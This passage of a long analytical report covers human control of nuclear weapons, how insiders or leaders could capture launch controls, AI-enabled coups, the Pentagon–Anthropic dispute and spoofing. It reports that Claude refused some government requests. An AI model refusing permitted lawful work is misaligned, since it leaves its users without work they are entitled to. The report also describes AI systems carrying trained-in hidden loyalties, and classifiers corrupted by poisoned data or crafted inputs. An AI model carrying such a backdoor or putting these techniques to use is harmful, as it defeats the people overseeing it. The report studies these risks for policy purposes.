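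These cases are weaker evidence for human judgement than people often suppose. In 1979 and 1980 the decisive evidence was that the sensors showed no attack, and a program could have checked the displays against the sensors. Only the accounts of 1960 and 1983 mention anyone reasoning from politics or strategy. The Soviet Union was also protected by a posture that allowed its leaders to wait. The record is biased towards false alarms that were caught, because one that started a nuclear war would have left few people to study it. None of the cases tests the opposite mistake, in which an officer disbelieves a real attack and the weapons fail the "always" half of the always/never dilemma.

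### What states have promised

All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with India and Pakistan, have endorsed some form of human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Their wording differs in which of three steps it covers: informing the decision (collecting and analysing the evidence and preparing the options), making it (the leader's choice), and executing it (transmitting the order and launching the weapons).

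| Statement | Informing | Decision | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom and France, August 2022 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Not in its clause on human action | Assumes the president decides | Yes |
| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | Not mentioned | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" | Relevant weapons stay under human control |
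| India, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| United States, May 2026 | Yes | Assumes the president decides | Yes |

Suppose an AI analyzes satellite and radar data, concludes that an attack is under way, and recommends retaliation. If the president then gives the order, the arrangement satisfies the Biden–Xi statement. It also satisfies section 1638 if people carry out the order. The 2022 statement is stricter because it requires human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision. Now suppose that people assess the warning and the president decides, but software alone sends the order to the missiles and fires them. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, but not section 1638 or the 2022 statement.

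Even under the strictest version, people can disagree about which actions are critical. The American report of May 2026 promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, but omits the earlier phrase about all critical actions. The omission may be only an editing change, but on a literal reading, one analyst somewhere in the warning process might be enough to satisfy the new wording.

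Russia's report to the treaty's 2026 review conference gives human judgement a "decisive role" in the nuclear field but does not tie that role to any step. Russia has also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, on the ground that international law does not define them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* prefers such terms because they at least raise the question of what the person is supposed to do. Both positions have merit, since that is the right question, but the terms are so vague that a government could claim to satisfy them with almost any arrangement. France's 2026 report refers to its 2022 commitment, and Pakistan has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle.

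In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting the American promise to keep people in the decision to Pentagon staff in mid-2021. He says they found the idea odd, and that it got into the 2022 nuclear review partly because they had bigger concerns. His former colleague Pranay Vaddi counts it as a success that Washington and Beijing both published the same sentence after the Biden–Xi meeting, but would not call it an agreement. AI Frontiers argues that the shared sentence was easy to obtain because neither leader would have considered handing over the decision. If so, the most widely shared promise covers the step that leaders were least likely to automate.

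### Approval and filtered information

Automation bias can lead a person in the loop to act on a false output, or to overlook a danger because the machine did not flag it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop of thirty specialists, refers to considerable research on this, including cases of people following a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. Participants also worried that people who rely on machines would lose the skill to manage without them.

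Nuclear history offers something close to a field test of keeping people in the decision. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an automatic order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that one obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake and ignored standard procedure. By contrast, the American bomber command responded to false numbers on two days in June 1980, even though by the second day it had good reason to distrust the display.

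Neither case is a controlled experiment, and the difference between them may have little to do with national temperament. Soviet operators knew that their warning equipment was unreliable. The American duty controller was allowed to protect the bombers even on ambiguous data, and starting their engines was easy to reverse, so he may have acted as a precaution without believing the data. The Pentagon's decision to escalate after NORAD had called the data false is harder to excuse.

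A leader can also control every formal step and still have little control over the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical, fully automated chain from raw sensor data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader makes the decision, so there is technically a human in the loop, but everything he knows about the attack has come through the same machine, and he has nothing to check it against. In 1980 the officers had a second display with data directly from some of the sensors, and the disagreement between displays showed them that something was wrong. If an AI merged everything into one picture, they might lose that warning.

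Software can filter a president's options as thoroughly as it filters the evidence. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of responses that omits the more creative or peaceful ones. The president could choose anything on the list, but might never learn what the software had left off. In a related problem that Vaddi describes, a president might approve one broad option, and autonomous weapons already in the region might then pick out and strike the individual targets. The United States has nothing like this in its nuclear delivery systems, and Vaddi was speculating about thirty years from now.

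AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow a machine's advice against it. That is plausible for the order to launch, but it is a weaker reply to General Shanahan's concern that AI could shape a leader's view of a crisis without being noticed. Shanahan has also warned that AI which merges separate sources into one picture may create false confidence in that picture.

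For these reasons the Arms Control Association, which Kimball directs, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Kimball's objection is partly political, because governments have not agreed what the phrase means, have no rules or means of holding each other to it, and have not held sustained talks on putting it into practice. He also expects AI to speed up warfare until people have too little time to judge anything. A president with two minutes and one recommendation would still be in the loop but would probably add little to the decision.

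### What AI does now and what it could improve

Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command and control as well as conventional forces. Public evidence suggests that adoption is slower in nuclear command and control. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States uses older, rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces, for example to combine data from several command centres for early warning. It is probably exploring machine learning, and outsiders do not seem to know whether it is considering generative AI, the kind used in chatbots. Much of the American system is too old to run modern AI. The workshop's participants knew of no agreed American guidance for deciding where AI should be used.

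Analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That is suggestive, but a military might not publish its most sensitive requests.

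Some analysts think AI belongs in parts of this system. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he expects AI to be very useful in detecting attacks, but he would keep it out of the decision to use the weapons. Vaddi argues that if AI detected and analysed an attack a few minutes sooner, the president would have those minutes to consider whether to ride it out.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, gives more specific examples. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. In September 2026 the Pentagon's innovation unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar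 and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

These tools would have had mixed results against the five false alarms. Software that tracked speed and altitude might well have rejected the moon. A check for faulty equipment could have flagged the nonsense numbers of 1980, though much simpler software could have done that too, and NORAD afterwards changed the format of its messages. In 1983 a better program might have coped with the lighting, but a computer's assessment had raised the alarm. The Norwegian rocket is the hardest case, because the radar had correctly detected a launch and the operators needed notice of it from Norway.

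Agahi notes that American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war with Iran, which greatly shortened the process, but she is cautious about relying on the results. She presents the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of trusting such assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

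It is also unclear whether AI would give leaders more time to decide. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions, leaving leaders with less time than before. Others hoped that AI could counter some human biases. Participants also pointed out that governments can create decision time without AI, for instance by changing doctrine. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches properly. The Soviet posture of waiting for explosions gained time without better software, although it meant accepting the loss of many weapons.

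Podvig thinks Soviet operators dismissed false alarms partly because they had seen the equipment fail so often. An AI that removed most false alarms would make the warning system better on an ordinary day, but it would also give the people on duty less reason to doubt the system. When it eventually made a mistake, they might be less likely to catch it than Petrov was.

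## Can insiders or leaders capture the control?

Petrov could refuse to believe his equipment, but he had no say in its rules or software, which other people had written and installed. Every automatic control depends on people to set its rules, issue the credentials it accepts, and update its software, and someone can switch it off. A person who takes over any of these powers can use the control for their own ends without having to break it.

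### Rules, credentials, updates and the off switch

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority, describes standing orders code-named Furtherance. From 1957 to 1968, they called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. An officer who followed them correctly would have struck China even if only the Soviet Union had attacked. President Johnson revised the orders after every adviser at a meeting in October 1968 recommended it. The government wrote these orders deliberately, and nobody had captured them. But someone who captured the power to write such orders could turn a forbidden act into a required one, and the officers below would think they were following procedure.

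Credentials determine whose orders the control accepts. American presidents prove their identity with a card known as the biscuit, and a machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates a new code for it every day. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the attempt on his life in 1981. Losing control of the office that issues the cards would be much more serious than losing one card, because whoever captured that office could make an impostor pass for the president or make the real president fail the check.

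Capture is hardest to notice when insiders or leaders control the software updates. An update can change what a control does while the written rule stays the same, so an official who reads the rule finds nothing wrong. Inspectors can check a simple program that compares two codes much more easily than a large AI model, whose behaviour even its developers cannot fully predict.

If insiders or leaders gain the power to switch off a control, the effect depends on what happens when the control stops. When a company switches off its screening of DNA orders, every order goes through. But a warhead should stay locked if its lock stops working, so switching off the lock denies the weapon to its owner.

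### The Soviet briefcase in August 1991

Insiders cut a national leader off from his nuclear controls during the Soviet coup of August 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev was on holiday in Crimea when senior officials, including his defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, tried to remove him from power. On 18 August they cut his communications, including the link to his nuclear briefcase, the terminal through which he would have approved a launch. The officers in charge of the briefcase took it back to Moscow the next day. Yazov had a second terminal, and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had a third.

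How much power this gave the plotters is disputed. On one view, cutting the link made a launch harder, because the system required an approval that Gorbachev could no longer give. Blair argued in the 1990s that the General Staff held the launch codes and could have launched without permission from any political leader. According to some accounts, the commanders of the rocket forces, air force and navy agreed to ignore orders from the plotters. That is possible, but the evidence is largely later recollections, and once the coup had failed these men had good reason to say they had opposed it. There is little evidence that the plotters wanted to use the weapons.

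There is no serious doubt that Gorbachev himself lost access. He was still the lawful president, but the plotters only had to control his communications to shut him out, without stealing or guessing a code.

### What an American launch order proves

In the United States, the lawful leader is a harder problem than insiders. Only the president can order nuclear use, and no one else has to agree. This power is known as sole authority, and the National Security Council made it policy in 1948. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* traces it to President Truman's wish to limit what his generals could do, so it began as a protection against insiders.

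Exceptions to presidential control over nuclear weapons took decades to end. In the 1950s Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they couldn't reach him in time. The last formal permission of this kind seems to have ended in 1992, and until 1997 submarine crews who had lost contact with their superiors were still technically able to launch. President Kennedy saw little logic in the president holding this authority, saying in 1962 that "History had given him this power".

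Knight-Boyle describes how an order would travel. A military aide follows the president with a case, the "football", containing communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. The president contacts a command centre, normally the one at the Pentagon, proves his identity with the biscuit and chooses an option. Within a minute, the centre could send the order as an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with a sealed card from their safe. Submarines could launch their missiles about fifteen minutes after the order arrives, and land-based crews could launch theirs much sooner.

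The two-person rule applies at the end of this chain. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles. Both members of a crew must turn their keys together to cast one vote to launch, and two votes are enough. One rogue officer therefore can't launch anything. But because only two crews are needed, the squadron can still launch if it loses the other three to an enemy attack, or if all six officers in those crews refuse a presidential order.

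The launch crew's code card, like the president's "biscuit", proves who sent an order but not that he had good reasons for it. A crew in an underground bunker has almost no information about those reasons. Feaver told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers presume an order is legal if it reaches them through the chain of command.

Any judgement about legality or sanity therefore has to come earlier, from the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Robert Kehler, who once held that post, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning, he would ask whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. At first he would say that he needed more information rather than refuse. He thought it implausible that officers would simply carry out an illegal order, and with no attack on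 the way, they would have time to ask questions.

This is a safeguard against a sudden, inexplicable order, but it has limits. The Arms Control Association warns that the procedure emphasises speed so much that a president might rush commanders into a first strike without apparent cause. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but refusing a lawful one can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime, so an officer who is unsure whether an order is legal risks severe punishment by refusing it. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

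The safeguard is weakest in a war, when a nuclear order would not look strange. The law of armed conflict requires that an attack be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a strike killing seven million Russian civilians could be proportionate if planners could show that it would save 170 million Americans. He was not very worried about a president who went mad on an ordinary day, but he said there was not "much protection" against one who was erratic in a war.

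### The informal checks of 1974 and 2021

Officials have twice tried to add a check. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military officers to get approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon gave a nuclear order. Knight-Boyle's source is a 2014 obituary of Schlesinger, and no written instruction appears to be public. Nixon formally kept sole command until he resigned, according to Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon*.

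The 2021 episode is better documented because General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, testified about it. Around the end of Donald Trump's first term, Milley assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack. He also told officers involved in nuclear command to call him if an order came. In a memorandum to Congress in September 2021, he wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, and that he would join the call authenticating an order so he could make sure the president was fully informed. By this account, he was asking officers to follow the procedure, which is much less than Schlesinger reportedly asked for.

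Neither president gave a nuclear order, so neither check was tested. Knight-Boyle points out that if a president had given one, officers would have had no duty to obey Schlesinger or Milley, and both men might have been unable to stop it. Wellerstein reports that William Perry, a later defence secretary, confirmed that a determined president could easily bypass the secretary. The 1986 law that sets out the normal chain of command also allows the president to direct otherwise.

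An unlawful check would be dangerous even if it worked. If Schlesinger had blocked a lawful order, he would have exceeded his authority and taken control of the weapons, which is capture even if his motives were good. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman consider depending on military disobedience without clear legal backing both unreliable and constitutionally harmful.

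Secrecy also makes such checks hard to study. In April 2026 a former CIA officer claimed on a podcast that a general had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* reports that nobody has corroborated the story and that the White House called it false.

### Requiring someone else to agree

Lawful reforms would make a named person or body responsible for checking the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, recommends that the president consult senior officials, including the attorney general, as far as time allows. The other main proposals, most of them bills in Congress, apply only when the United States would use nuclear weapons first or is not under attack.

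| Proposal | What it adds | Who holds the check |
|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu's bill | No money for a first-use strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorised the strike | Congress |
| Peters's bill | The defence secretary certifies to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal | A presidential appointee |
| Betts and Waxman's proposal | The defence secretary certifies that the order is valid, and the attorney general that it is legal | Two presidential appointees |
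| H.R. 8902 | The defence secretary notifies Congress before carrying out an order, if Congress has not declared war | Nobody; notice is not consent |
| NTI's proposal | Consultation | Nobody; the president may ignore the advice |

The usual objection to requiring a second official's consent is that a president under attack might have less than ten minutes to decide, and the second official might be dead or out of reach. This is a strong argument against requiring consent for retaliation, but a weak one against requiring it for first use. According to the Congressional Research Service, people on both sides of the debate accept that there would be no time to consult Congress during a nuclear attack, but some argue that there would be time in less extreme cases.

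Wellerstein describes an objection based on deterrence. If a launch needs several people, an enemy may hope to prevent it by killing one of them, or may expect them to hesitate. The objection is stronger for a country whose weapons might not survive a first strike. It is also partly an empirical claim, and Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* reports that Pakistan requires consensus in a council before a launch, so at least one nuclear state has accepted the risk in its formal rules.

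The constitutional objection is that Congress cannot take away the president's power to command forces in war. Knight-Boyle adds that a veto for an unelected official would be undemocratic. The Markey–Lieu bill is meant to avoid the problem by using Congress's control of public money. Sirota, in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, argues that the bill would also give officers a legal ground to refuse a first strike unless they saw proof that Congress had approved it. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) argues that statutory rules for nuclear weapons are constitutional. But courts have never settled the question and would be unlikely to do so in the hours before a strike.

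The bill also defines any nuclear attack as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. Read literally, this would forbid a launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. Supporters may welcome that because it would prevent retaliation against a false alarm, but opponents would say that it removes the option the whole system was built to provide. The exception also relies on two officials whom the president chose.

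Appointees are the weakest check on a determined president. The Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) asks whether an officer's refusal could restrain a president willing to fire and replace anyone who refuses. The same question applies to a defence secretary or an attorney general. Congress is a stronger check because the president cannot dismiss its members, but it is also the slowest.

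Other reforms would keep the president's launch authority but reduce the pressure to use it quickly. Perry and his co-author Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert and end launch on warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after technicians switch them off, and that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert. Dumbacher describes another proposal, in which a president would decide during an attack but order the military to wait until a set time to act. These measures would help a president who might make a hasty mistake, but would do little to stop one who had already decided to launch.

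Knight-Boyle concludes that nobody has yet found a replacement for sole authority whose drawbacks are acceptable, and that no president is likely to limit his own power. She is probably right about the politics, since few members of Congress have supported the bills, although 61 per cent of Americans in one poll were uncomfortable with sole authority. But the case against a congressional check on first use outside a war seems to rest more on doubts about whether such a check is constitutional than on any clear military disadvantage.

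### A program as the second key

A program could hold the second key instead of a person, so that the command centre could not transmit an order until the program had classified it as lawful. Nobody could frighten or dismiss the program, and it could check the order within the time available.

The obvious people to write the program's test of legality are the military lawyers who already review the prepared strike options, and they work for the president. Even honest lawyers would struggle to write the test. In Weaver's example, the legality of the strike depends on a prediction that it would save 170 million people, and the program would probably have to get that prediction from the planners who designed the strike. A retired military lawyer whom Knight-Boyle quotes says that whether a nuclear reprisal is lawful may be "in the eye of the beholder", so the program would apply one person's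 view every time.

The president could also replace the program. If the executive branch installs it on its own authority, the next administration can remove it, as with any other launch procedure. Congress could require the program by law, but the law would achieve little unless someone outside the president's control approved the updates and held the off switch. The military would want a way to bypass the program in case it failed during an attack, and the president would presumably control that too.

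Software might still slow a leader down. A president can dismiss an officer immediately, but replacing a certified program throughout the launch system could take weeks and would involve many people who might object or tell Congress. That could stop an impulsive leader, but not a patient one who made the change long before he needed it.

### When fewer people have to obey

Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Some of those people may refuse, which limits leaders even where the law does not. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this limit. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and technicians, a small group could seize power without them.

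Leaders or insiders could capture the control in several ways. A head of state could openly replace people with AI systems built to obey him. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a system that the government then deploys. This would capture the power to update the system, perhaps before the government receives it, and because AI systems help to build later ones, the loyalty might spread to their successors. A few people could also gain sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, weapons development or cyberattack.

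The argument is a forecast, and no coup of this kind has happened. It depends on AI becoming good enough to replace most of the people needed to seize power, including those who handle physical equipment. AI could make abuse easier to catch in some ways, since an inspector can run the same test thousands of times on a program but not on a general. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, and to let outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties.

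For nuclear weapons, the danger is greater higher in the chain of command than at the final launch, where two willing crews are already enough. Kehler's questions are a safeguard because a person at the command centre would ask them. If a government replaced that officer with an AI system trained to transmit any authenticated order, it would remove one of the few points at which somebody might object. A promise to keep humans in the decision would not prevent this, because the president's involvement would be enough to satisfy it.

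### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute reached the courts over whether a supplier may build limits into a military system that its user cannot remove, though the case did not involve weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company's court filing says that the Pentagon insisted that September on "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

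The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how to fight wars. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The government could also point to Claude's record. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the ruling, reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Commanders could not be sure that it would do a lawful task when they needed it.

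Anthropic argues that current AI models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military makes operational decisions and says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use. The company also argues that the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety, and that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile foreign actors.

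Courts have split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation, made under a law that defines a supply-chain risk largely in terms of an adversary's sabotage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a law with a broader definition. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the case depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it might alter Claude's design to stop it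 from performing authorised tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

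Each side has identified a real danger of capture. A company that can change a model the military depends on has a kind of power over the military, and voters cannot remove the company's executives. But a limit of "all lawful uses" restrains the government only if someone other than the user decides what is lawful. Giving the Pentagon the supplier's power to update the model would remove the first danger and make the second worse.

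Whatever their merits, Anthropic's two limits did not bind the Pentagon in practice, because it could change suppliers. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems, and the September ruling lets the removal continue.

### Evidence that a control can bind its owner

The best evidence would be a case in which the lawful owner wanted to do something forbidden, used every power he had to get around the control, and failed. None of the episodes above qualifies. Nixon and Trump never gave the order. The 1991 plotters did shut out an owner, but by capturing his communications. A court in California ruled against the government's treatment of a supplier, but the Pentagon could still remove the supplier's product under another law.

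Governments could get some evidence without waiting for a crisis, though it would be weaker than evidence from a real one. Inspectors who do not answer to the leader could check who is able to change the rules, issue credentials, approve updates and switch the control off. If the leader, or people he can dismiss, can do any of these alone, the control does not bind him. An exercise could then test how officers respond to an unlawful order. Kehler used to run exercises at Strategic Command on scenarios outside its planning guidance. Wellerstein read the 2017 Senate testimony as showing that the military had no formal procedure for a president who insists on an order. In the exercise, someone playing the president could give the order, repeat it after the officers object, and dismiss the first officer who refuses, to see what the replacement does.

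## Can false signals deceive the control?

Spoofing works even on a control that nobody has taken over. To resist it, a control has to verify that a message came from the stated source, that nobody altered it on the way, and that its contents are true. Cryptography is very good at verifying the first two but cannot verify the third.

### What a signature proves

For example, a thermometer in a storeroom might send temperature readings to an office. The two share a secret key *k*, which is a long random number. For each reading *m*, the thermometer uses the key to calculate a short tag, *t* = F(*k*, *m*), and sends both the reading and the tag. The office repeats the calculation and compares the tags. If someone changes the reading from 30 degrees to 5, the tags no longer match, and nobody without the key can work out the correct tag for the new reading. If the tags match, the office can conclude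 that the reading came from the thermometer and that nobody changed it.

If somebody holds an ice pack against the thermometer, it measures 5 degrees and sends that reading with a correct tag, although the room is at 30. The cryptography has worked as intended, because the tag depends only on the key and the message. To find out whether the reading is true, the office needs other evidence, such as a second thermometer on the opposite wall.

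Cryptographic checks can show who sent a message and whether it was altered on the way. They are enough to show a crew that an order is real, because an order makes no claim about the world. A warning does make such a claim, so it can pass both checks and still be false. The exercise data that filled American screens in 1979 could have passed both, since it came from NORAD's own computer and nobody needed to alter it on the way.

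Warning systems try to check whether an attack is real by measuring the same event in physically different ways. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes how American satellites detect the heat of a launch, ground radars track the missile, and analysts at NORAD compare the two. To fake an attack, someone would have to fool both kinds of sensor consistently or corrupt the data where they are combined. Corrupting the combined data would be a common-mode failure, and software that merges all the data into one picture makes that point a more attractive target. When Hruby and Miller wrote, China relied entirely on ground-based sensors and so had less to compare. In Russia, an automatic warning goes to the leadership while the duty officer uses a separate channel to argue that it is a mistake.

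### Forged media and the leader's beliefs

A forged recording can do harm without entering the warning system. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. Several feared that an adversary could manipulate what a president believes before or during a crisis, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". The forgery might be a video of a trusted person, sent over ordinary unsecured channels. An adversary could use it to provoke retaliation for an attack that had not happened, which would be a failure of "never". It could also make the president doubt reports of a real attack or the readiness and loyalty of his own forces, and either doubt would weaken "always".

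*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that a convincing forgery might push leaders towards a nuclear response because missiles fly too fast for them to check whether it is real. This seems unlikely if the forgery is the only evidence of an attack. A president who saw a video of an enemy leader announcing a launch would presumably ask whether satellites had detected it, and they would not have. The danger is greater when a forgery coincides with a mistaken warning. Petrov dismissed his alarm partly because a surprise attack made no political sense to him. An officer who had spent the week watching forged speeches about imminent war would have less reason to doubt the alarm.

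Digital signatures would help only a little. If a government signed its official statements, forged ones would lack a valid signature. But leaders also rely on leaks, intercepted calls and news footage, which carry no signature even when they are genuine.

The specialists raised two other problems. A language model can produce a detailed, polished briefing in seconds, and a president might take the polish as a sign that his staff had weighed the evidence. Adversaries might send tailored messages to the private phones of people who run the nuclear forces. The organisation would struggle to detect these messages because only the recipient would see them. Shaw and colleagues collected expert opinion rather than cases, so their findings don't measure how likely these problems are.

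### Corrupted training data and crafted inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, such as "missile" and "not a missile". Hruby and Miller describe two ways to make one go wrong. Data poisoning corrupts the examples from which the program learns. A crafted input is an image altered so that a normally trained program puts it in the wrong category. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice, but it has to be carefully chosen, since random noise of the same size would usually not cause an error.

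A valid signature on a set of training examples proves that these are the examples the supplier sent, but not that the supplier labelled them correctly. Signatures also don't help if someone alters the object in front of a sensor instead of the image file, because the sensor will sign an accurate picture of the altered object.

Researchers have demonstrated both methods against ordinary machine learning systems, but the claim that either would work against NC3 is an inference. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, call the discussion of AI's effect on nuclear risk "largely speculative", partly because the nuclear systems are so opaque. Changing what a satellite records from orbit would be harder than changing a few pixels in a file. Hruby and Miller also cite a prediction that nuclear systems will use rules written by people because the consequences of failure are so severe.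 Such a program would have no training data to poison.

A learning program for nuclear warning would have an unusual weakness because its designers, lacking data from a nuclear war, would have to train it partly on simulations. Sabotage or an accidental error in a simulation could train the program to mistake other signals for an attack or to miss a real one.

| Deception | Demonstrated elsewhere | In nuclear warning and command |
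|---|---|---|
| Forged audio or video | Yes; AI systems already produce convincing forgeries | Inferred |
| Poisoned training data | Yes, in machine learning research | Inferred |
| Inputs crafted to mislead a classifier | Yes, especially with images | Inferred |
| Normal readings shown during sabotage | Yes; Stuxnet | Inferred, though accidents have put false attacks on screens |
| Tampering with a protective system | Yes; Triton | Inferred |

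### Two attacks on industrial plants

Stuxnet was a malicious program, discovered in 2010, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Analysts who took the program apart reported that it made the centrifuges malfunction while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. This account rests mainly on the code, because Iran has said little about what its operators saw. If it is right, the operators added little protection, because their readings came through equipment that the attackers had corrupted. They needed a measurement that didn't pass through that equipment.

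Attackers used the Triton malware against a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that automatically shuts down a process when it becomes dangerous. McAfee's *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems* dates the attack to August 2017 and places it in the Middle East's petrochemical industry. In an alert that December, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) described the code as specifically crafted to compromise these controllers.

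The attackers apparently made a mistake. According to Dark Reading's *Industrial Safety Systems in the Bullseye* (2018), two of the safety systems shut the process down, and the outage led investigators to the code. They found nothing built to cause physical damage, and McAfee considers the attackers' goal unclear.

Triton is closer to capture than to spoofing, since the attackers were trying to control the safety system rather than feed it false readings. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), which calls the same code TRISIS, reports that the attack did not depend on any inherent flaw in the manufacturer's products. Even a well-made protective system can therefore be compromised by someone who can reach its controllers and change their instructions.

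The shutdown is also evidence in favor of fail-safe design, but the attack was discovered by luck. If the attackers had made no mistake, the controllers might have continued to appear normal after they could no longer protect anyone. A nuclear warning system has no equally safe way to stop, because a blank screen during a crisis might look like the start of an attack.

### Cameras that the inspected state could tamper with

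Nuclear inspectors have long experience of getting trustworthy readings from buildings that others control. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use, has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) explains that such devices must work while inspectors are away, for example for three months, and that inspectors must be able to recognise falsified data.

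Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, set out how this works. Before the agency approves a device, experts look for weaknesses on the assumption that the adversary is the plant's operator, with the host government's support. The protection then has several layers:

1. A case that reveals tampering encloses the sensor, its secret keys and any cable carrying unsigned data.
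2. The device signs the data before they leave the case, preferably close to the sensor.
3. Inspectors examine the cases and seals, partly at random.
4. The equipment stays sealed during shipping and storage, when somebody could otherwise alter it unnoticed.

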